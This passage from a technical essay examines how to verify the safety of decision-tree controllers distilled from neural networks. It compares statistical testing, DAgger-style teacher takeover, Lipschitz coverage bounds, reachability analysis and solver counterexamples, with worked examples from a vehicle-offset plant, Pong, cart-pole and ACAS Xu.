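- **Worst case:** for every allowed start and every allowed sequence of disturbances, the cost of the run is 0.

The expected cost is the long-run share of runs that fail. A controller can meet a bound on this cost and still fail on rare runs, and the bound does not limit where those failures occur.

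A surrogate that chooses a wrong action on 0.1% of the steps in its own 100-step runs makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average, so up to 10% of runs can contain one. If the starting offset is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, a tenth of runs start between 0.8 and 1. The surrogate might make one mistake in each of those runs and none in any other. If a single mistake is fatal, as in the ditch plant, a vehicle that always joins the road in that range will fail every time, although the error rate averaged over all starts is still 0.1%.

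Averaging also hides the worst disturbances, because random pushes partly cancel. A hundred independent pushes, each anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, typically add up to about 0.6 in either direction, while a steady wind that pushes by 0.1 every time adds up to 10. Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2020), in *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions*, used a version of DAgger to train a network that steers a simulated boat around five obstacles. Their teacher allows for the worst push from wind and currents within a fixed range. But they tested the network only under random pushes, and left for future work a proof that it is safe from every starting state.

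If there are only a few possible starting states, a low enough average failure rate proves that the controller is safe from all of them. With no disturbances and 1,000 equally likely starts, one bad start would make the failure rate at least 0.1%, so a proof that the rate is lower would show that no start fails. With so few starts, an engineer could also run the controller from each one. When the state is continuous, there are infinitely many starts, and any one of them can fail without changing the average failure rate.

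### How much a clean test can show

If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, the probability that 50 runs all succeed is (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. So with 95% confidence, 50 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 5.8%. The 50 clean pole-balancing runs that Al-Tamari and Kadour described as a mathematical proof support no stronger claim.

| Runs, all clean | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
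|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

These figures are a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also applies to tests with failures. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists values for the lower confidence level of 90%. For 50 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.5% with no failures, 7.6% with one and 17.8% with five.

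*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to approve controllers whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the policy either misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy can't score well by ending every run early. They repeat the test with different amounts of sensor and actuator noise to find the conditions under which they can certify the policy. But each certificate covers only random noise of a given strength, and the worst noise of that strength may be much more harmful. They rely on statistics because they cannot look inside the policy. Someone who has distilled a tree can inspect it, so they don't have the same reason to rely on statistics.

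The bound also assumes that the engineer didn't use the test to choose the policy, an easy mistake after DAgger. Suppose an engineer runs DAgger for 80 rounds, tests each tree on 50 runs and keeps one that never failed. With 80 trees tested, a bad one is much more likely to pass by chance. To have 95% confidence in whichever tree is chosen, the engineer must allow each tree only an 80th of the 5% risk, which raises the bound from 5.8% to 13.7%. Testing the chosen tree again on new runs avoids this correction.

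*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) combines a statistical test with a proof. Its teacher uses model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly solving an optimisation problem to plan several steps ahead and applying only the first action of each plan. The teacher provably tolerates action errors up to a fixed size. A test run counts as a success only if the learned controller's action stays within that distance of the teacher's at every state along the run, so every successful run is certain to be safe. The statistical test only estimates what fraction of starts lead to such runs. The guarantee therefore covers a stated fraction of random starts, at a stated confidence, and doesn't identify the starts it leaves out.

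### A gust that the tests left out

In the sideways-offset example, two rounds of DAgger produced a tree that settles within 0.07 of the centre line. If it starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and there are no gusts, it never leaves the track, so a million test runs under those conditions would all be clean.

However, the tree's outermost leaf outputs only −0.665 at every offset above 0.9. The vehicle there follows next y = 1.2y − 0.665, so it cannot recover from an offset beyond 3.325, such as when a gust pushes it to 3.4.

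| Steps after the gust | Offset with the tree in control | Offset with the teacher in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3.42 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.55 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 3.99 | 0.001 |
| 17 | 4.99 | below 0.001 |
| 18 | 5.32 | below 0.001 |

The vehicle leaves the track at step 18. If the gust had pushed it to 3.3 instead, the tree would have brought it back, but the offset would have taken 26 steps to fall below 0.9.

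If a gust like this occurs in one run in 10,000, a test of 50 runs will miss it 99.5% of the time. The statistical conclusion from that test would still be correct, since the failure rate is far below 5.8%. But the worst-case claim is false if gusts of this size are allowed. More rounds of DAgger would help only if some training run reached offsets this large.

### Letting the teacher take over

Several variants of DAgger hand control back to the teacher when a run looks risky. They differ in the signal that triggers the change.

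*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger for a car in a racing simulator. The teacher was a rule-based program that knew the exact positions of the road and the other cars, while the surrogate was a network that saw only a camera image. A second network used the surrogate's internal features to predict whether its steering would differ from the teacher's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the teacher drove. With this safeguard, even a cloned surrogate drove perfectly on three test tracks, with the teacher in control 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of training on the states the second network flagged, the surrogate drove perfectly too.

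Zhang and Cho state that their safeguard avoids dangerous situations if the second network is good. That network also learns from examples, so it can have the same gaps as the surrogate. In the offset example, the tree's action is within 0.035 of the teacher's at every recorded offset, so with a threshold of 0.05 every training example would be labeled "safe". Nothing in those examples would teach a predictor to flag y = 3.4, where the two actions differ by 1.715.

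When the teacher is a network, an engineer can compare the actions directly instead of predicting the difference. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, found problems with that too. A single threshold on the difference is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it, and the two policies sometimes agree by chance in a dangerous state. EnsembleDAgger therefore also trains several networks on the same data and uses the variation in their actions as a measure of doubt. This variation is usually small near the training data and larger elsewhere. The surrogate acts only if its action is close to the teacher's and the networks' actions are close to each other.

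In a pendulum experiment, Menda and colleagues tested the two rules separately, repeating six rounds of training 30 times. No run with the doubt rule left the region from which the teacher could recover, while some runs with direct comparison did, at both thresholds they tried. This is good evidence that doubt was the better signal for the pendulum, but no failures in 30 repetitions of a round is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

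Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, and Menda and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar and unsafe are not the same. Dangerous states can be familiar if the teacher often has to pass close to a hazard. Doubt probably has a further problem with decision trees, because ten trees fitted to slightly different samples of the offset data would all extend their outermost leaves without limit. At y = 3.4 they would agree closely on a wrong output near −0.665.

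*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses the teacher's typical path to decide when to switch control. From recorded teacher runs, it computes a tube made up of one region per time step, which should contain every state the teacher can reach from a small set of starts. The teacher takes over when the state nears the edge of the tube and gives control back once the state is closer to the middle. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, control switched 84 times on average before the surrogate could do the task alone, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with separate thresholds for taking and returning control. (The counts in the paper's appendix differ but are in the same order.) TubeDAgger's final surrogate scored 9,135, lower than EnsembleDAgger's 10,790 and LazyDAgger's 10,197.

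The experiments used tubes computed at 80% confidence, so there is up to a one-in-five chance that a tube is too small. A tube also shows where the teacher goes, which is only a rough guide to where the surrogate is safe. By the time the state nears the tube's edge, the teacher may no longer be able to bring it back. Lemmel and colleagues suggest computing a second tube for the finished surrogate and checking that it lies inside the teacher's. Even if it does, they conclude only that the surrogate is, with a certain probability, as safe as the teacher.

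If the safeguard operates only during training, the finished surrogate runs without it, and Lee's drone policies mostly failed when they flew that way. If the safeguard stays on after deployment, the engineer has to install the network alongside the tree and verify both, which defeats much of the purpose of distilling.

### Stopping when the data run out

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a surrogate that can abandon a run. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, finds all the policies in a given class that match every recorded teacher action. It picks one of them to act and a few others as validators. The surrogate stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action than the acting policy.

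A disagreement means the data no longer determine the right action. In the offset example, recordings made on the centre line fit the rules "always 0" and "−0.7y" equally well. Both give 0 at y = 0, but they disagree as soon as a gust moves the vehicle. If one rule controlled the vehicle and the other was a validator, the surrogate would stop at once instead of drifting off the track.

The algorithm cannot identify which of the matching policies is closest to the teacher, so it needs validators that work against any of them. It chooses the validators using recordings from the environment where the surrogate will work, which contain the states the teacher visits but not its actions. The proof that a few validators are enough relies on symmetry. If a rival policy and K validators are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that the rival disagrees with the acting policy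 before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). An argument from game theory extends this from one distribution to every possible rival, and the number of validators does not depend on the horizon.

The rate at which the surrogate stops in the training environment shrinks roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where n is the number of recordings from each environment and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Its expected extra cost before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the highest possible cost, shrinks at roughly the same rate. For the class of trees with 31 tests, log|Π| is about 316. With ten million recordings from each environment, the full formula gives, with 95% confidence, a stopping rate of at most 2.4% in the training environment and an expected extra cost of at most about 10% of the maximum in the new one. With 100,000 recordings from each, the bound on extra cost is higher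 than the maximum and therefore uninformative.

This guarantee is also statistical, so it doesn't cover what the surrogate will do in a large gust if none of the recordings contains one. It counts costs only until the surrogate stops, which makes it more suitable for a car that can pull over than for a drone in the air. For cases like the drone, Goel and colleagues analyse a version that hands control to the teacher instead of stopping and counts the cost of the whole run. The basic guarantee also assumes that the class contains the teacher. They have a version for classes that don't, but it gets weaker the more the best available policy differs from the teacher, and a small tree often will differ.

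### A condition that is enough

A proof about every run can avoid probabilities altogether. The engineer chooses a region that contains every allowed start and no unsafe state, and then proves two things:

- At every state in the region, the surrogate's action is within ε of the teacher's.
- With the teacher in control, the state stays in the region even if each action is off by up to ε and any allowed disturbance occurs.

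A run begins inside the region, where the surrogate's error is at most ε, so the next state is also inside. The same reasoning applies at each later state. The error bound therefore holds at every state the run can reach, so errors cannot compound out of control.

The tree from DAgger's second round satisfies this condition between −1 and 1, where ε is 0.035. The teacher halves every offset, so from an offset of 1 it can absorb a total push of 0.5 and still be within 1 at the next step. The tree's error uses 0.035 of that, leaving 0.465 for the wind. This proves that a vehicle that starts within 1 of the centre will stay there forever if no gust exceeds 0.465 per step. The limit is nearly exact. In a steady wind of 0.48, a vehicle that starts at 1 passes 5 after 22 steps with the tree in control, whereas the teacher would settle at 0.96. The proof does not cover a gust that pushes the vehicle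 to 3.4, so an engineer who expects such gusts needs a larger region and a better tree.

The tolerance can also be built into the teacher. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, first choose ε and then design an MPC teacher that keeps a safety margin in its plans. If the plant can multiply differences between states by L at each step, and an action error of size ε moves the state by at most cε, the margin n steps ahead is

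cε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1).

With this margin, a teacher that can find a plan from the starting state can also find one from every later state, as long as no error exceeds ε. But the margin can grow quickly. In the offset plant, L is 1.2 and c is 1, so the margin is 26ε after 10 steps and 187ε after 20. On a track that extends 5 to either side, a teacher that plans 20 steps ahead would have no room left unless ε was below 0.027.

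### Covering the region with samples

The surrogate's error has to be small at every state in the region, but the engineer can check only a finite number of states. A *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, makes it possible to draw conclusions about the states in between. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, prove that if every state in the region is within a distance δ of a sample, the surrogate's error anywhere is at most

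ε_D + (L_teacher + L_surrogate)δ,

where ε_D is the largest error at any sample. Moving from a state to the nearest sample changes the teacher's action by at most L_teacher × δ and the surrogate's by at most L_surrogate × δ, and at the sample itself the two differ by at most ε_D.

For one state variable, this takes few samples. Suppose a smooth surrogate for the offset plant has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7, like the teacher, and is within 0.01 of the teacher at every sample. To keep the error below 0.5 everywhere on the track, δ can be 0.35, and 15 evenly spaced samples from −5 to 5 are enough. The teacher can withstand a total push of 2.5 anywhere on the track, so allowing 0.5 for the surrogate's error leaves 2 for gusts.

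A tree has no Lipschitz constant, but its action is constant within each leaf. The same argument therefore applies within each leaf, provided every state has a nearby sample in the same leaf. The bound is then ε_D + L_teacher × δ. In the tree from DAgger's second round, the sample closest to y = 3.4 is at 0.98, a distance of 2.42. The error at that sample is 0.021, so the bound at 3.4 is 0.021 + 0.7 × 2.42 = 1.715, which is exactly the true error. This coverage check would have revealed the potential for large error in the outermost leaf without any gusts.

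Some methods find the largest error without sampling. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) computes it for a whole region by solving an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If this error is no larger than a robust teacher can tolerate, the surrogate is stable too.

*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) gives a safety guarantee that needs samples only along the boundary of the safe region. A control barrier function is positive inside that region and zero on its boundary, and a controller is safe if it never lets the function fall below zero. Any run that leaves the region has to cross the boundary, so the surrogate only needs to act correctly there. The theorem requires closely spaced samples on the boundary, a small error at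 each sample, a Lipschitz constant for the surrogate and a teacher with enough safety margin. The surrogate then stays within a slightly enlarged version of the region, even if it behaves quite differently from the teacher further inside.

Cosner and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, with samples 0.01 apart, and on a simulated car, with samples 0.1 apart. Both surrogates used camera images and stayed inside the safe region in every run shown. But the researchers acknowledge that finding the exact Lipschitz constants may be impractical, and the safety margins they chose for the car were probably much smaller than the theorem requires. The car's result is therefore another set of clean test runs, because the theorem that guided it probably doesn't guarantee safety with those margins.

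The number of samples needed for dense coverage grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when querying the teacher everywhere. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 10^12 points for six variables. Sampling only the boundary reduces this by a factor of only about eight, because a six-dimensional cube has 12 faces with 10^10 points each. Alsmeier and colleagues also match the teacher's derivatives in training, which lowered both the error at the samples and the surrogate's Lipschitz constant in their pendulum experiment. This allows wider spacing and therefore fewer samples, but the number needed still grows exponentially with dimension.

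### When the teacher is not safe

A perfect copy of an unsafe teacher is also unsafe. The pendulum teacher that Menda and colleagues used could apply only a limited torque, and from some starting states it never reached its target. A copy with no imitation error would fail from the same states, and a safeguard that handed control to the teacher would not prevent those failures.

Existing proofs avoid this problem by starting from teachers that engineers designed to be safe, such as robust MPC or a controller based on a barrier function. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has a record of high returns but no proof that it tolerates any error, however small. Showing that a tree stays within ε of such a network everywhere would not prove that the tree is safe. The engineer has to prove directly that the tree controls the plant safely, which makes the comparison with the network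 unnecessary.

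## What formal verification finds when the surrogate is in control

To prove directly that a tree controls a plant safely, an engineer gives a program the tree, the plant's equations, the allowed starting states and the unsafe states. The program either follows all possible runs at once or searches for a run that reaches an unsafe state.

### Following all runs at once

*Reachability analysis* computes a set containing every state the closed loop can reach, then checks whether that set includes any unsafe states. For the tree from DAgger's second round, this takes only simple arithmetic. The leaf above 0.9 outputs −0.665, so offsets from 0.9 to 1 become offsets from 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.665 = 0.415 to 1.2 × 1 − 0.665 = 0.535. The same calculation for the other 19 leaves shows that a vehicle starting anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.535 of the centre one step later. This range lies inside the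 starting range, so the same bound holds at every later step and the vehicle never leaves the track. Gusts of up to 0.465 per step widen the range to at most 1, which still keeps the vehicle on the track. This gust limit is the same as before, but the calculation doesn't involve the teacher.

Suppose the allowed starts extend to 3.4 on either side. Offsets from 0.9 to 3.4 become 0.415 to 3.415, which is partly outside the starting range, so the program has to continue. The upper end keeps moving outwards and passes 5 at step 18, as the vehicle did after the gust. No training run went beyond an offset of 1, but the tree still outputs an action there, and the program calculates the resulting offsets. If the starts extend only to 3.3, the upper end falls to 3.295 and the proof succeeds.

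The proof depends on the accuracy of the plant equation. If the true growth factor were 1.25 instead of 1.2, an offset of 3.3 would become 3.46, and the proof for starts up to 3.3 would be wrong. The proof for starts up to 1 would still hold because it has a larger margin.

### Why simple leaves help

With a more complicated controller, the program usually has to work with bounds. For example, if its only bounds are −1 to 1 for the offset and −0.7 to 0.7 for the teacher's action, it must allow for an offset of 1 together with an action of +0.7, even though that combination never occurs. It then computes that the next offset is between −1.9 and 1.9. After three steps the computed range extends beyond 5, although the teacher halves the offset at every step. Such a set is an *over-approximation*. It includes every reachable state, so it can prove safety, but the result is inconclusive if it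 also includes unsafe states.

A constant leaf avoids this problem because the action is the same number throughout the leaf. With a linear leaf, the program can substitute −0.7y into the plant equation and get 0.5y exactly. The plant itself can still make a proof fail. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a linear controller that steered a simulated vehicle past two obstacles in every sampled run, yet the computed sets overlapped one of the obstacles. This was probably because the vehicle's equations contain sines and cosines, which their method replaces with straight-line bounds. The proof succeeded when they used a network controller and added a training penalty on the size of the computed sets.

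The other approach uses a constraint solver. The engineer writes the allowed starting states, the controller's rule, the plant's equations at each step and the definition of failure as constraints, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any values it finds describe a failing run, called a *counterexample*. If it shows that none exist, the controller is safe for the steps covered.

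Networks make these lists long. Most use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each neuron adds a variable and a choice between two cases. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) wrote out the constraints for a network with a single hidden neuron and for an equivalent tree with three leaves. The network needed five conditions and an extra variable, while the tree needed two conditions. They also timed controllers of this size on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Checking the network took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) for runs longer than 38 steps. The tree could be checked within that time for longer runs, but it also took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 64 steps.

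### The Pong tree that missed

Bastani and colleagues used a solver on a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state is the ball's position and velocity and the position of the paddle, which moves along the bottom of the screen. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 wide, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2. The maximum score is 250, one point for each step of a full run. The teacher network averaged the maximum over 50 runs, and VIPER's 31-node tree also played perfectly.

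Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't check infinitely many steps, so they reduced the problem to proving that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest ball to cross the screen twice. Once the ball is back, the same argument applies. Every constraint is linear, which suits a solver, because the ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree's action is constant in each leaf. Even so, a tree with 16 leaves allows 16^40 sequences of leaves over 40 steps, and the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

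The solver, Z3, found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can miss it. The network doesn't fail from there, so distillation introduced the fault. Neither the perfect score nor VIPER's training on the tree's own runs had revealed it. Bastani and colleagues add that the network may have other faults, since they had no way to check it.

Two repairs fix the controller. Studying the counterexample revealed a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, so the first repair adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The second leaves the tree alone and lengthens the paddle by one unit. The solver proved for each repair that no counterexample remained, and every check took less than 5 seconds. The longer paddle extends only half a unit further at each end, so the original tree must have been missing the ball by no more than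 that.

### Ten steps of a balancing pole

The proof by Bastani and colleagues for a pole on a moving cart covers much less. The tree had one test and two leaves, and it kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in test runs. They wanted to show that the pole never tips too far if the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed, all start within 0.05 of zero. To simplify the problem, they limited the proof to the first ten steps and replaced the plant's equations with linear ones that are accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 then finished in 1.5 seconds.

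This proof covers every allowed starting state but only a twentieth of the length of a test run, so a pole that tips slowly could still fall at step 50. Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for a set of states that the system never leaves, as in Pong, and replacing the linear approximation with upper and lower bounds on the true equations.

They also proved a result with no time limit for a different tree. Its teacher was a controller designed to bring the pole to rest, and each of its leaves held a linear formula instead of a constant. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always falling during a run, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If such a function exists, every run in the region it covers settles at the target. The computer found one in 3.9 seconds, for a region that includes every state with all four numbers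 within 0.03 of zero. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the plant and only the formula in the leaf around the target. Other leaves apply different formulas, so the proof holds only for runs that stay in that leaf.

Even a very simple distilled controller can fail such a check. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) distilled 50 linear controllers from a network rewarded only for keeping a pendulum above the horizontal. A verifier proved 35 of them safe. They then trained a network with an extra reward for keeping the pendulum moving, and the verifier could not prove the safety of any of the 50 linear controllers distilled from it. Some of those controllers may have been safe, since a failed proof does not show that a controller is unsafe. But a linear controller has very few parameters, and a network trained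 with both rewards gives it more to copy than safety alone.

### Collisions in a compressed aircraft system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. They then trained 45 small neural networks, the surrogate, to reproduce an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space.

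These networks became a popular test for verification tools, but most researchers checked single decisions. A typical check is whether the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, which does not prove that the turn prevents a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the closed loop. They made assumptions favorable to the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

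One method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. The controller's action is then constant within each grid cell, so running a network once gives the action for the whole cell. The search works backwards from 1.27 million groups of collision states. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions where the networks would have given the necessary command. If repeating this leads back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the program has found a complete run from an ordinary start to a collision.

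The verification usually took less than a minute to find a run that ended in a collision. Bak and Tran replayed such runs without the rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one run, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path.

They also simulated encounters with random starts. About one run in 88,000 ended in a collision when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million did when they began at different altitudes and converged. The simulations missed whole classes of failure. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no collision involved an unmanned aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. For converging altitudes, no simulated collision involved a speed above 343 feet per second, but the search found one at 964.

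Bak and Tran's search also proved the system safe for part of the operating range, with the unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and checked the distance between the aircraft once per second. It applies to the rounded controller, so a real aircraft would need to round its inputs in the same way.

The original table might also fail in some of these situations, so compression did not necessarily cause the collisions. Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table. In one case, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but too late to avoid a collision. They suggest extending the range, which copying the table more faithfully would not do.

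### Probabilities for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal distilled drone networks into trees with 97.9% fidelity, then verified the trees for a team of five drones that had to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a random process. The trees satisfied 16 of the 18 properties checked, including all five safety properties. For example, the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The two failures concerned performance. The drones found all three targets in time with probability 43.8% instead of the required 50%, and they divided up the work less often than required.

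The 0.3% collision probability is an average over random starting positions, so it does not guarantee safety in the worst case. It is also an estimate, because the full team has too many joint states to check. Farooq and Iqbal instead analysed the drones in pairs, modelled the others from 1,000 recorded runs and added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs. They acknowledge that the result may not be a true upper limit. For seven drones, the estimate was 0.41%, with a worst-case modelling error of 1.68 percentage points. They write that the total would still be below the 1% limit, but the error alone exceeds that limit.

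The paper also examines whether the result holds for the networks. Its theorem bounds the network's probability of failure by the tree's plus Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. With 200 steps and a 2.1% error rate, Tε is 4.2, so the bound is useless because it exceeds 1. The networks were therefore simulated for 10,000 runs, of which 0.2% had collisions, close to the tree's 0.3%. This agreement is good evidence for random starts like those in the test, but it comes from simulation and not from the verified tree. The rates probably match partly because only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred when drones were about to collide.

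### Searching for failures to train on

A counterexample can also become a training example. On calm days, DAgger never queries the teacher at an offset of 3.4, because no run gets there. A verifier that allows starting offsets up to 3.4 finds that offset by searching, and the teacher's action there is −2.38. Suppose the refitted tree gives this example its own leaf, with a threshold halfway between 3.4 and the nearest other example at 0.98. The new leaf then covers every offset above 2.19, and its action moves the vehicle inwards from any of them up to 5, so this one example repairs the whole right side. The engineer still has to run the verifier again, because the left side has the same fault and refitting can create new faults.

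In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) automated such a loop for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock without exceeding a speed limit. They trained two small networks together, without a teacher. One controls the spacecraft, and the other is a certificate that assigns a number to each state. The number must be low at every allowed start, high at every unsafe state, and lower after each step until the craft docks. If a verifier confirms these conditions, every run docks safely. If it finds a state that breaks a condition, the loop adds several nearby states to the training data and retrains both networks.

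In its basic form, the loop produced a verified controller in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours. Fixing the certificate's values in advance for docked and unsafe states let the loop succeed for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, but not up to 4 or 5 metres. To go further, Mandal and colleagues built a chain of controllers, each of which brings the craft into the region where the next is verified. A chain of five covered 11 metres and took less than six hours. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that training on counterexamples has a general weakness, because it is unclear which states to add and how many.

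*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) uses a method closer to the original DAgger algorithm to train a network that keeps Pac-Man away from ghosts. The teacher is a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely each move is to keep Pac-Man safe for the next eight steps. In each round the network plays 4,000 games, and the algorithm adds to the training data only the states where one of the network's estimates is off by more than 0.2. After five rounds, Pac-Man stayed safe for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the teacher and 18% for a network trained on the same number of random states.

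The labels come from formal methods, but the algorithm finds states by playing, so it can miss a failure that never occurs in its games. It provides no safety proof, and even its teacher loses often. The comparison with random states is a weak test of the method's new part, because plain DAgger, which keeps every visited state, might have done just as well.

### Repairs many steps before the failure

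If an engineer responds to a counterexample by forbidding only the last action before the failure, the change often comes too late to prevent it. Suppose the steering in the offset plant is limited to 0.5 in either direction. Above an offset of 2.5, even full steering towards the centre cannot stop the vehicle from moving outwards, because 1.2y − 0.5 is greater than y. A vehicle at 2.6 leaves the track within 18 steps whatever the controller does. The engineer needs to change the earlier action that let the offset grow past 2.5.

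Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call the states from which failure is unavoidable the *losing set*. Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide the state space into boxes with one action each:

1. Compute the reachable states step by step until some of them fail.
2. Look for another action in the failing box that would keep the plant safe.
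3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that keep the plant safe for one step longer. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Combine the repairs. Two of them may need different actions in the same box, so a solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller.
5. Compute the reachable states again from the first step that the changes affect.

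If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller has passed the reachability check. Otherwise it reports that the result is unknown.

One of the test controllers drove a simulated car and had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability check found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds, and unlike the original, the repaired version has a proof. The repair changed 39 boxes, some of which the sampled runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these boxes contained rare real failures or whether the computed sets were too large.

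The second task was cruise control, where a car must not hit the one in front. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for runs of any length. When it knew the losing set in advance, it changed the action in about 8% of boxes, whereas retraining on counterexamples until the controller passed changed about 97%. Large changes risk spoiling behaviour that was already good.

Kresse and colleagues trained their controllers without a teacher and did not test decision trees. But a tree with constant leaves also divides the state space into boxes with one action each, so their method should work for it too. The extra test at the top of the Pong tree was a manual repair of this kind. The main obstacle is size, since the tests used systems with few state variables and searching many steps back takes a lot of computation.

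### Turning the network into an equivalent tree

A proof about a distilled tree does not by itself apply to the network, because the two can choose different actions in states where nobody has compared them. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state, which leaves no imitation error to compound.

The conversion relies on a ReLU neuron having only two cases. The first test in the tree checks whether the first hidden neuron's input is positive. On one branch the neuron outputs 0, and on the other it outputs a linear formula, so the next neuron's input is linear on each branch and can become the next test. The algorithm skips any test whose result follows from earlier ones. After the last neuron, it compares the formulas for the network's outputs and stores in the leaf the action with the highest value.

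Each test combines all the inputs instead of using just one, so the tree is harder to read than an ordinary decision tree. It can also be very large. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, its size grows at most polynomially with the width of the network's layers, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs and layers. Chang and colleagues converted each of their small test networks in less than a minute.

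Checking the converted tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on MountainCar, and up to twice as fast on CartPole. These checks computed over-approximations one or two steps at a time. When the solver treated a whole CartPole run as one problem, it exceeded the 60,000-second limit for every tree and network on runs longer than ten steps.

Because the two controllers are equivalent, an engineer can verify the tree and run the network. The tree also reproduces any unsafe action of the network, so any counterexample applies to both.
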